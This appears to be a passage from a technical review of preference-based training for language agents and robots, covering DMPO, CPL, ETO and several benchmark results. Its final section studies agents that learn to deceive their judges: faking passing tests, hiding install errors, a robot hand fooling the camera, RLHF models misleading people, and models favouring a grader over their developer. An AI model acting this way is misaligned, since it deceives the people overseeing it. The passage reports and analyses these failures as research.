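DMPO doesn't solve the problem of randomness either. The formula for d\* may describe a distribution that no policy can produce. In the gamble, it would multiply the ratio of winning to losing states by e¹⁰, but the agent can choose only whether to gamble. Shi and colleagues write that in general "no loss function can rigorously optimize the RL objective" in changing environments with many turns. They call their loss a good approximation that is exact in many cases.

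Dividing by c_T also changes the assumption about the judge, who now compares the average reward per step instead of the total. In the grid, every step has a reward of −1, so every run averages −1, and this judge would have no preference between reaching the goal in 5 steps and reaching it in 50.

The motive for DMPO is also weaker for language agents. A robot that stumbles can return to a position it has been in before, but a language agent's state includes everything that has happened so far, so every state after an unusual action is also unusual.

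Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, accept that Z is a problem but object that Shi and colleagues never justify dividing by length. They train conversational agents and compare segments with equal numbers of turns, so that Z cancels without division. They find the turn where a conversation went wrong, generate a better continuation from that point, and select the same number of turns from each version.

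Their loss sums the ordinary log-ratios with a weight of 1 on every turn. These equal weights don't follow from their derivation, which starts from the same distribution d as DMPO. With three turns, a loss derived this way should count the first turn three times and the second twice. The telescoping sum justifies equal weights better, since both segments start from the same conversation. But this justification is incomplete, because the segments can end in states with different values and the other speaker's replies are unpredictable.

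Ma and colleagues also object that Shi and colleagues count the discount twice, once in d and once in the judge's sum. This is less serious than it sounds, because γᵗ appears in both d^π and d^ref and cancels from their ratio, leaving only the discount in the judge's sum to affect the loss.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

DPO and DMPO both start from rewards and have to eliminate the state values. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) avoids this step by assuming that the judge follows the regret model. Regret already compares each action with the best the agent could have done from the same state, so no state values remain.

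By adding a bonus for acting unpredictably, Hejna and colleagues avoid the need to search for the best behaviour under each new reward estimate. Apart from a constant, this bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and its weight is α in their paper and β here. The optimal advantage is then simply

$$A^*(s,a) = \beta\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

Putting this into the regret model gives a loss that depends only on the policy:

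$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\,\operatorname{logistic}\!\left(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^w\mid s_t^w) - \beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)\right)$$

Suppose a policy on the grid steps towards the goal 88% of the time and away from it 12% of the time. The log-probabilities of the two actions then differ by 2. If we compare three steps towards the goal with three steps away, with β = 1 and no discounting, the total log-probabilities differ by 6. The loss therefore gives a 99.8% probability that the steps towards the goal are preferred, the same as the regret model.

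Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model. CPL also avoids the undetermined constant in learned rewards, because the policy's action probabilities must sum to one in every state, and adding a constant to all their logarithms would change that sum.

Compared with DPO over many steps, CPL makes different demands on the data:

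| | DPO over many steps | CPL |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Total reward | Regret |
| Starting states | Must be the same | Can differ |
| Lengths | Can differ if both runs finish | Must be the same |
| Random environments | Biased by luck | Correct if the judge ignores luck |
| Policy is drawn towards | The reference policy | Acting at random |

CPL therefore suits short clips cut from anywhere in a robot's recordings, and unlike SP3O it can learn from a fixed set of them. The two clips in a comparison have to be the same length because each extra action adds a negative number to the sum of log-probabilities. Five actions with a probability of 90% each have a total log-probability of −0.53, and ten have −1.05, so the longer clip would score worse even if every action in it was equally good.

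With few comparisons, CPL may give high probability to actions that no judge has seen. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, where judges have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% has the same loss as one with 10%, 10% and 80%, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two. DPO has the same weakness, since its loss also depends only on the relative probabilities of the compared responses.

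The fix for this problem is to multiply the losing segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the loss per comparison is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so the first policy, which stays with the actions in the data, now has the lower loss.

### The same loss for different judges

Single-choice DPO is a special case of this approach. If each segment is one action and both start from the same state, the state's value cancels and the regret model becomes the Bradley–Terry model for rewards. If the KL penalty replaces the bonus for unpredictability, CPL's loss contains log(π/π_ref) instead of log π. Without discounting, this loss is identical to the multi-step DPO loss.

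The same loss is therefore justified under two models of the judge. If the judge adds up rewards, the loss is correct for complete runs that start in the same state of a deterministic environment. If the judge follows the regret model, with the KL penalty included in the advantages, the loss is also correct for environments with random transitions and for segments that start in different states.

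A judge who follows the regret model ignores whether the gamble paid off and considers only that it was worse by 1 on average. Such a judge prefers a in 27% of comparisons, and the loss that previously produced a policy choosing a 57% of the time now produces the right policy. But the judge must know that the gamble fails 40% of the time, which isn't visible in any single attempt. Judges who see only that an agent took a risk and won 10 are likely to prefer that attempt, whatever model the trainer has assumed.

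## What DPO-style training has done for language-model agents and robots

Most tests of DPO on agents use small models and tasks that a program can score. In these tests, changing which runs go into the pairs has often affected results more than changing the loss, and DPO and reinforcement learning have each done better in some comparisons.

### Failures against expert runs

An early method, ETO (Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization), first trains a language model to imitate expert runs. The model then attempts the training tasks itself, and ETO automatically pairs its failures with expert runs on the same tasks. DPO trains the model to prefer the expert run in each pair. The improved model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

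Shi and colleagues re-ran ETO when they tested DMPO, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that matches a description from a simulated website. In ScienceWorld, it carries out school science experiments in a world described in text. Both give partial credit, from 0 to 1:

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks |
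|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without extra training | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.644 |
| Imitating experts | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Imitating experts and the agent's own successes | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

ETO did better than imitating experts alone in all three columns. Imitating the agent's own successes worked better than ETO on familiar tasks, but slightly worse than imitating experts alone on unfamiliar ones. Learning from failures may therefore generalise better than copying more successes, though the evidence comes from only one model and one benchmark.

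*Trial and Error* (2024), which introduced ETO, acknowledges that the method treats the agent as if it had gone wrong from the first action. If the agent made ten sensible moves before a mistake, training also discourages any of those moves that differ from the expert's. *Trial and Error* suggests using GPT-4 to find the first bad action and comparing the runs only from there, much as SDPO later did with conversations.

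DMPO looks slightly better in the table than ETO, which uses the DPO loss. Shi and colleagues also compared the two losses on identical pairs, without filtering out losing runs that repeated actions or ended in meaningless words. They used two base models and added ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but its average advantage was only 0.006. The largest gap favoured DPO, which scored 0.474 to DMPO's 0.433 on familiar ALFWorld tasks. Even that gap could be chance, because each score comes from 140 tasks that either succeed or fail and has a standard error of about 0.04.

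Removing the noisy losing runs had a bigger effect than changing the loss. It raised DMPO's score on WebShop from 0.666 to 0.701. DPO scored 0.641 with the noisy runs, while ETO, which uses the DPO loss without them, scored 0.698. ETO also gathers pairs repeatedly, so the filter may not account for all of that gain. With the noisy runs removed, the choice of loss made little difference on WebShop.

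### Mathematics with a code interpreter

The researchers who derived the multi-step DPO loss for tool-using agents tested it on mathematics problems. The agent could write Python code, read the output and try again, for up to six rounds. Each training cycle had three stages:

1. The agent made 30 attempts at each problem, 20 with the current model and ten with the previous one.
2. A program sorted the attempts by their final answers. It discarded correct ones in which the last code had failed and the agent had ignored the error, since the agent had probably memorised the answer.
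3. The program paired a random correct attempt with a random wrong one for each problem, and the agent trained on the 15,000 to 20,000 resulting pairs.

The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a small Google model, solved on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems):

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked solutions | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Then imitating its own correct attempts | 79.2 | 47.3 |
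| Or three cycles of DPO without masking the tool's output | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| Or multi-step DPO, one cycle | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| Multi-step DPO, two cycles | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| Multi-step DPO, three cycles | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Three cycles, keeping the original reference policy | 79.9 | 48.0 |

Comparing the third and sixth rows shows the benefit of masking. Across four base models, it raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points on each benchmark. Learning from wrong attempts also helped, as multi-step DPO beat imitation of correct attempts by at least 1.7 points in every case.

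Replacing the reference policy after each cycle raised scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. It also gradually removes the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. That probably does little harm when a program can check the answer, but all the tests were in mathematics, so we don't know whether the agent got worse at anything else.

Training mostly helped the agent solve on its first try problems that it could already solve with repeated attempts. When the agent had more than 16 attempts and needed only one to be right, the trained and untrained versions did about equally well.

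### Whole runs or single steps

A pair of whole runs doesn't show which step caused a failure, so several groups tried comparing individual steps. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) estimates the value of a step by letting the agent finish the task from that point. It then builds pairs of better and worse actions and trains on them together with pairs of whole runs.

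In *Agent Q* (2024), DPO on final outcomes clearly improved an agent that uses websites but left it below human performance, which the researchers attributed to too little exploration. They therefore added a tree search in which each node is a web page together with the agent's history. At each page, the language model proposes a fixed number of actions, the search tries promising ones, and the results update the estimated value of the choices that led to them. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Agent Q combines this search with the model's criticism of its own actions and with DPO on runs from earlier policies. Because Agent Q changes so many things at once, any improvement over outcome-based DPO isn't evidence for step pairs in particular.

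In a closer comparison from September 2026, *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan the use of search engines and a Python tool. The current version of the model attempted each question four times. A program scored the attempts mainly on whether the final answer was right, with small deductions for tool calls and extra steps, and paired the highest-scoring attempt with the lowest-scoring one.

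The first version of the method applied DPO to whole runs. The second added a step-level loss. It matched each step of the winning run with the most similar step of the losing one, keeping the steps in order, and applied the DPO loss to each match. The third also multiplied each loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the policy already assigns to the correct preference. A pair with p = 0.95 then gets a hundredth of the weight of a pair with p = 0.5, which keeps easy pairs from outweighing hard ones.

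| Training | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4% | 60.0% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| DPO on whole runs | 61.6% | 61.5% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| With matched steps | 76.0% | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| With matched steps and extra weight on hard pairs | 81.6% | 81.5% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 77.2% | 33.1% | 40.0% |

Bamboogle and 2Wiki are sets of questions that require several searches, GAIA tests general assistants, and AIME is a mathematics competition. Adding matched steps improved every score by at least 13 points. The AIME result is the least certain because the 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so the rise from 30.0% to 43.3% is a rise from nine correct answers to thirteen.

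This is good evidence for adding a step-level loss, but it doesn't show that the labels identified the bad steps. No judge compared the matched steps. Each inherited its label from the whole run, so a sensible search in a failed run still counted as the worse action. The step-level loss also averages over the matches, which stops long runs from counting for more, and gives each match its own weight. Those changes could explain much of the gain. Testing this would require comparing inherited labels with labels from branching on the same runs.

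### When the winning run becomes less likely

DPO can make the winning run less likely along with the losing one. In the mathematics experiments, this made the agent's reasoning collapse after a few training steps when the learning rate was high, meaning that each update made large changes.

The researchers explain this through the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the policy. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so the losing run's term becomes large as that run becomes very unlikely. The update then mostly suppresses the losing run. The loss doesn't prevent this from also lowering the probability of the winning run, which often shares phrases and behaviors with the losing one.

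One remedy is to add a second loss that directly makes the winning run more likely. In the third cycle of mathematics training, this raised the average log-probability of winning runs from −166 to −126, but it also raised that of losing runs from −350 to −222, and the agent's score on MATH fell from 51.2% to 49.5%. The added loss did help an agent that had barely begun to imitate worked solutions, raising its MATH score after one cycle from 27.9% to 30.1%.

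A drop in the preferred run's probability is therefore a warning sign, but not always a fault. For a well-trained agent, lower learning rates and pairs from its own recent attempts prevented the collapse without the extra loss. Recent attempts help because the agent still gives both runs a reasonable probability when training starts, so neither term dominates.

Long runs cause a related problem because the loss adds up a log-ratio for every step. If the winning run has ten steps and the losing run has 50, raising the log-probability of each winning step by 0.1 widens the gap between the two totals by 1, while lowering that of each losing step by 0.1 widens it by 5. The easiest way to reduce the loss is then to make every step of the losing run less likely, including the good ones.

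Shi and colleagues tested this on ScienceWorld by splitting the unfiltered losing runs by length into three groups with equal numbers of pairs. DPO's results fell quickly as the losing runs got longer, while DMPO's held up. They credit DMPO's division by length, but DMPO also gives late steps less weight, and the late steps in these runs were often meaningless. On WebShop, a low discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of late steps, worked best with unfiltered runs, and a high one worked best with clean runs. So the weighting probably accounts for some of DMPO's robustness.

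### Fixed pairs go stale

Preference pairs from an old policy show mistakes that the agent may no longer make and omit its new ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, measured the effect on teams of two small language models. The two agents summarise a post, write a program, call software functions or plan a trip, and a program with access to the true reward compares their joint results.

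The fixed dataset had 80 pairs, from which they kept the 16 with the best winners. The fresh data had the same total, but they collected 20 pairs in each of four rounds and added the four best each time. They trained one set of agents with DPO and another with a reward model followed by reinforcement learning:

| Task | DPO, fixed pairs | DPO, fresh pairs | Reward model, fixed pairs | Reward model, fresh pairs |
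|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary quality | 87.1 | 88.7 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Programs that pass tests | 23.0 | 58.5 | 46.4 | 59.7 |
| Correct function calls | 3.1 | 15.3 | 7.5 | 14.8 |
| Trips without obvious errors | 46.8 | 43.2 | 63.6 | 69.8 |

Fresh pairs helped in seven of the eight comparisons, all except DPO on travel planning, and DPO gained most on programming. Gradually reducing the weight of older pairs, instead of counting all pairs equally, helped in the same seven. For example, it added ten points to the reward-model agents' summaries.

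Fresh pairs also need to be varied. Over the three cycles of mathematics training, the share of correct attempts rose from 47% to 76%, and the attempts became more alike. When all 30 attempts came from the current model, the MATH score stopped improving in the third cycle and ended at 49.5%. The score reached 51.2% when ten of the 30 came from the previous model.

The value of β matters for the same reason. In the first cycle, β = 0.01 gave the largest improvement on GSM8K, because the agent could move furthest from its reference policy. But that agent's attempts quickly became less varied, which made them poorer training data in later cycles. After three cycles it solved 50.1% of MATH problems, compared with 51.2% for β = 0.1 and 49.7% for β = 0.5. A β chosen on a single fixed dataset may therefore be too low for repeated training.

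Six attempts at each problem produced a usable correct run for 60% of the problems, 12 attempts for 83%, and 30 for 92.5%. The agent scored 49.2% on MATH with six attempts and 51.2% with either 12 or 30, so 12 attempts achieved the same score as 30 with less than half the computing.

### Fitting a reward model first

Since DPO can represent the same preferences as a separate reward model, any difference in results has to come from limited data, the networks or the training process. Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches in two arrangements. In one, each agent saw only its own part of the conversation, and in the other the agents shared everything:

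| Task | Separate, DPO | Separate, reward model | Shared, DPO | Shared, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary quality | 92.9 | 86.3 | 87.4 | 92.0 |
| Programs that pass tests | 58.8 | 61.0 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Correct function calls | 15.6 | 22.7 | 48.3 | 38.5 |
| Trips without obvious errors | 41.5 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 76.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the reward model generally does better than DPO. This holds for separate agents, where the reward model did better on three of four tasks, but with shared information each method did better on two. The difference is clearest in travel planning by separate agents. Two untrained agents working in parallel produced trips without obvious errors 66.2% of the time, and DPO made them much worse.

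A reward model can score attempts that are not in the training pairs, while DPO learns only from the recorded runs. This may be why DPO did worse on travel planning, where a plan can go wrong in many ways and the training pairs include few of them.

The two-stage method's advantage depends on which reinforcement-learning algorithm it uses after fitting the reward. The figures above come from a form of GRPO. When Liu and colleagues switched to algorithms that train another network to predict future reward, the quality of the separate agents' summaries fell from 86.3 to below 27. They suggest that errors in the reward model passed into the predictions and made training unstable.

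They also tried comparison runs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, which resembles ETO's use of experts. This improved DPO by six to seven points on programming, function calls and travel, but lowered its summary score from 92.9 to 74.6. A small agent may be unable to reproduce what makes a stronger model's run good. In that case, training on the pair teaches it to avoid its own behaviour without giving it an alternative it can carry out.

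### DPO against reinforcement learning on the task's reward

When a program can check the result, a trainer can skip the pairs and use the check as a verifiable reward. GRPO and DPO then have more in common than their formulas suggest. Truong and colleagues show that if K attempts include m successes and n failures, and rewards are 1 or 0, the basic GRPO update is

$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\times\text{average over all success–failure pairs of}\left[\nabla\log\pi(\tau^{+})-\nabla\log\pi(\tau^{-})\right]$$

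Here τ⁺ is a successful run, τ⁻ is a failed one, and ∇ log π is the change in the network that makes a run more likely. DPO uses the same difference for each pair, so both methods push the network toward successful runs and away from failed ones.

GRPO and DPO weight their updates differently. With one success in four attempts, GRPO's weight is 0.43, regardless of how strongly the policy already favours the successful run. DPO's weight is β times the logistic function of minus the learned gap, so it falls from 0.5β when the gap is zero to about 0.05β when the gap reaches 3. DPO's updates from a pair therefore shrink as it learns that pair. The equivalence also leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each update.

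Head-to-head results are mixed. In experiments by Truong and colleagues, DPO on whole runs did worse than Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for agents that gives the final reward to every step. The DPO version with matched steps beat Flow-GRPO on three of four benchmarks, and the one with extra weight on hard pairs beat it on all four. On AIME, that last version led by three problems out of 30.

Truong and colleagues present DPO as more efficient because it avoids repeated sampling from the current policy. But their method makes four new attempts at every question, just as GRPO would, so its success is evidence for the loss it uses, not for training on fixed data. The pairing rule also shares a weakness with tournaments, because it produces a winner even when all four attempts are wrong. Deductions for tool calls and steps then determine the winner, so training encourages the shortest wrong run.

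Liu and colleagues compared the methods on single agents, with preference labels computed from the same rewards that GRPO and PPO received:

| Training | Summary quality | Programs that pass | Correct function calls | Trips without obvious errors | Trips that also meet the user's requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 71.3 | 9.6 |
| DPO | 88.0 | 44.2 | 49.2 | 59.8 | 3.8 |
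| Reward model | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 91.7 | 61.8 | 50.2 | 74.5 | 25.0 |
| PPO | 94.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 73.2 | 14.5 |

DPO did worse than both GRPO and PPO on every measure, and on programming and travel it did worse than no training. The reward model did better than either on two measures, but only a small share of its trips met all the user's requests. Since the labels came from the rewards, turning the rewards into pairs could only remove information, and the largest loss was on the strictest measure.

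In the older result, by contrast, ETO beat PPO on WebShop and in both ScienceWorld tests (see the first table). But those PPO figures came from the paper that proposed ETO, and PPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

These experiments give little reason to prefer DPO when success can be checked reliably and the agent can make many new attempts. DPO has a stronger case when attempts are hard to collect, as with a physical robot, or when only a judge can see the important differences. Even then, the results on stale data suggest collecting new pairs periodically.

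### Robots

Direct methods suit robots because researchers often have recordings but can't safely let an untrained policy experiment. In the main early test, in 2023, researchers applied CPL to six tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. The recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A program cut the recordings into 64-step segments and labelled pairs of segments by regret, which it estimated from an expert policy.

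The main method compared with CPL learned a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning to the same recordings. With 10,000 comparisons and exact positions as input, CPL did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two did about equally well, but when each segment appeared in many comparisons, CPL led on four tasks and tied on one. CPL also trained faster, in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5, because it needs only one network.

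Those labels followed the regret model that CPL assumes. A smaller test used people's preferences about simulated hopping and walking robots, with either 100 or 500 labels per dataset. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Recordings | Labels | Reward model | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, mixed with expert runs | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, from earlier training | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
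| Hopper, mixed with expert runs | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, from earlier training | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The Preference Transformer, another reward-model method, uses a network that reads whole sequences. CPL was far ahead on one dataset and far behind on another. CPL's developers suspect that the labels in the second dataset didn't follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. With so few labels, they also had to train a network to predict the person's preferences and use it to label more pairs, which makes CPL less simple.

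*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) extended CPL by adding a label for whether each segment was safe, which a single preference does not show. Its method, PreSA, fits the preferences while requiring the policy to make safe segments more likely and unsafe ones less likely than the reference policy does. PreSA learns from recordings alone, without fitting separate models of reward and danger.

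PreSA was tested in simulation with 10,000 pairs, using labels computed from the true rewards and costs. It stayed within the safety limit on 14 of the 17 tasks reported in detail, compared with four for a two-stage method that learned models of reward and cost. But the two-stage method earned higher average rewards in all three groups of tasks, including 0.53 against PreSA's 0.28 in one group.

Gong and colleagues then collected labels from people for two simulated driving tasks, a junction and a U-turn. People judged 85% of PreSA's drives to be safe, compared with 63% for the two-stage method. CPL trained on overall preferences, without separate safety labels, reached 77%. There were too few drives to be confident that PreSA is safer than CPL.

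The strongest recent result on physical robots uses a reward model instead of DPO. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or careful placement, and choose the better of two runs on each quality separately. A reward model takes a run and the name of a quality, and scores the run on that quality. The policy then learns from the recorded runs with those scores as an input, so it can aim for high scores on several qualities at once.

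On four physical and two simulated tasks, each requiring a long series of movements, this method beat methods that used a single overall preference or a simple success signal by 38 percentage points. Part of the gain presumably comes from the richer labels, which can record a trade-off between speed and care that a single choice would hide. Because the method also changes how the policy learns, the result doesn't show whether DPO would do as well with the same labels.

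## When comparisons mislead: hidden events, conflicting aims and cyclic preferences

A careful, honest comparison can mislead training by hiding a trade-off between speed and care. It can also mislead when the judge misses something that matters, or when judges' preferences form a cycle, so that no set of scores fits them. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not fix any of these problems.

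### Runs that look alike to the judge

A judge has only *partial observation* of a run if a better or worse run could have looked the same. Suppose the agent ends both Run A and Run B by reporting that it has fixed the date library and that all the tests pass, and the judge sees only these reports. A real repair is worth 10 and an altered test 0. Run B's report is more confident, and the judge believes that 95% of reports like it follow a real repair, compared with 90% of reports like Run A's. The judge therefore expects Run B to be worth 9.5 and Run A 9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge prefers Run B 62% of the time. An attempt in which the agent admits that it couldn't find the bug might be worth 1, but it would almost always lose to Run B, even if Run B altered a test and is worth 0.

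Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training learns from such a judge. Let o(τ) be what the judge sees of run τ, and let B(τ′ | o) be the probability that the judge gives to τ′ having happened. The judge then scores the run by the return it expects:

$$R_{\text{seen}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\,R(\tau')$$

If comparisons are unlimited and a given run always looks the same, a reward model learns R_seen up to a constant. Reinforcement learning then maximises how good the runs look.

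In some of the earliest work on learning from comparisons, in 2017, OpenAI researchers used people's comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

Lang and colleagues identify two kinds of failure. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent looks better than the best policy would, and the judge overestimates the agent's value by more. In *overjustification*, the agent gives up real value so that the judge underestimates its value less.

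In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs graphics software while a judge reads a log. The agent can send error messages where nobody will see them. A successful installation still looks normal, but a failed one leaves no trace, so the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

Suppose that half of all installations succeed. A success is worth 10, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that silence means a hidden failure, silence looks worth −0.6:

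| Policy | True average | Average as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors. With these numbers, showing errors looks better to the judge only if the judge believes that, when no errors are shown, a failure is hidden more than two-thirds of the time.

But a judge's suspicion can cause overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the judge suspects that the agent did nothing when no message appears. The agent then learns to produce a long log that the user would rather not read.

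Lang and colleagues proved that if no truly optimal policy looks best to the judge, the learned policy shows at least one of these failures compared with a truly optimal one. The result also covers DPO, which fits the same choices. The problem would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, but such a judge would have little need to observe the agent.

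The researchers also tried giving the training program information about what the judge sees and believes. In four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this produced the right policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the labels didn't contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden errors. No comparison can therefore show how much the judge would mind that. The method also requires knowing the judge's beliefs, which is much harder with real people.

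### How often people approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge two small language models before and after reinforcement learning. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its reward came either from a model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, or from one that had learned from users' comparisons of chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. The other model wrote programs and received a reward if a program passed its two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

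People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program:

| Reward used in training | Judges' errors, before | Judges' errors, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

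People approved of the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the first reward, people did worse than chance. When defending a wrong answer, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, only the Chatbot Arena row tests a reward learned from pairwise comparisons, and the people in the study judged one output at a time. It is also unclear how well results from two 7-billion-parameter models apply to today's agents.

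### Models that side with their grader

A model can learn to mislead people without having a concept of a judge, because misleading outputs earn more reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models also act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. This is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, since a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader and developer favour the same behaviour.

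The researchers therefore gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership conflicting preferences. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

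A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied.

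The evidence about preference training is indirect, because the grader in these documents was a program that scores outputs, not a judge comparing runs. But if preference training has the same effect, an agent could work out what a new judge can't see and exploit it, rather than only repeating tricks that earned reward in the past.

### Showing more to the judge

Showing the judge all of Run B would reveal the altered test. This is the best remedy for short runs, but it works less well as runs get longer, because people skim and some model judges did worse than chance on long inputs. Even a complete record doesn't help a judge who wrongly believes that 1900 was a leap year. Showing the full record may also encourage the agent to make it look tidy, which is a form of overjustification.

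Judges can also use tools to check a run. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people could write and run their own tests, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. They still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. These were harder to read, and many passed all three to five of a judge's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set but every one of the judge's tests, while the original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the judge's first test. Tools therefore help most when they check things that the agent can't predict. Lang and colleagues suggest letting judges question the agent about what it did, but nobody yet knows how to ensure its answers are honest.

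The judge can also wait until the consequences are known. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that either answers a question at once or first asks the user for details. A judge can't tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does next. A seller's high opening price may also look like a mistake until the sale goes through.

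Waiting brings back the problem of luck, since a reckless decision sometimes turns out well. Some consequences also appear too late to be useful. After Run B, the library still treats 2100 as a leap year. If nobody uses it to calculate dates that far ahead, the mistake could go unnoticed until February 2100.

### When neither run is better

Even a judge who sees everything may be unable to say which of two runs is better, because each is better in a way that matters. Suppose one self-driving car finishes a trip in 20 minutes but brakes hard twice, and another takes 30 minutes and never brakes hard. If the judge has no settled view of how much extra travel time is acceptable to avoid a hard stop, the two drives are *incomparable*.

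Incomparable drives differ from tied ones. A judge who can't choose between a 20-minute drive with two hard stops and a 30-minute drive with none probably still couldn't choose if the second drive took 29 minutes. If the two drives were tied, saving that minute would make the second drive the better one.

Recording these pairs as ties therefore leads to a contradiction. The 30-minute and 29-minute careful drives would both get the same score as the fast one, and so the same score as each other, although everyone agrees that 29 minutes is better. Discarding incomparable pairs, as Christiano and colleagues did, avoids the contradiction but loses the evidence that speed and safety conflict. A "cannot tell" label is different, because more information might settle the comparison.

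Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, give the judge four possible answers: the first run is better, the second is better, they are tied, or they are incomparable. Each run has a separate hidden score for each aim, such as speed and safety. The researchers require that a model of the judge behave sensibly at the extremes:

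- If one run is far better on every aim, the most likely answer is that it is better.
- If the runs are equal on every aim, the most likely answer is a tie.
- If each run is far better on at least one aim, the most likely answer is that they are incomparable.

### Why the likelihood has more than one valley

The Bradley–Terry model is usually fitted by minimising the negative log of the answer's probability. This loss is a convex function of the score gap, so an optimiser that reaches a point where no small change lowers the loss has found the best fit.

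Drago and colleagues proved that with two or more aims, no model that meets their requirements has a convex loss for all four answers. Suppose the judge has called two drives incomparable. The model might give that answer a probability of 80% if the first drive is much faster and the second much safer, 80% if it is the other way round, and 10% if the drives are equal on both aims. The losses are then 0.22, 0.22 and 2.30. The loss is low in both cases of conflict and peaks between them, because the label records that the aims conflict but not which drive is better on which aim. An optimiser that starts on the wrong side of the peak may get stuck there.

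This matters less for large neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in their weights even with ordinary preference pairs. But it removes a guarantee that simpler reward models have.

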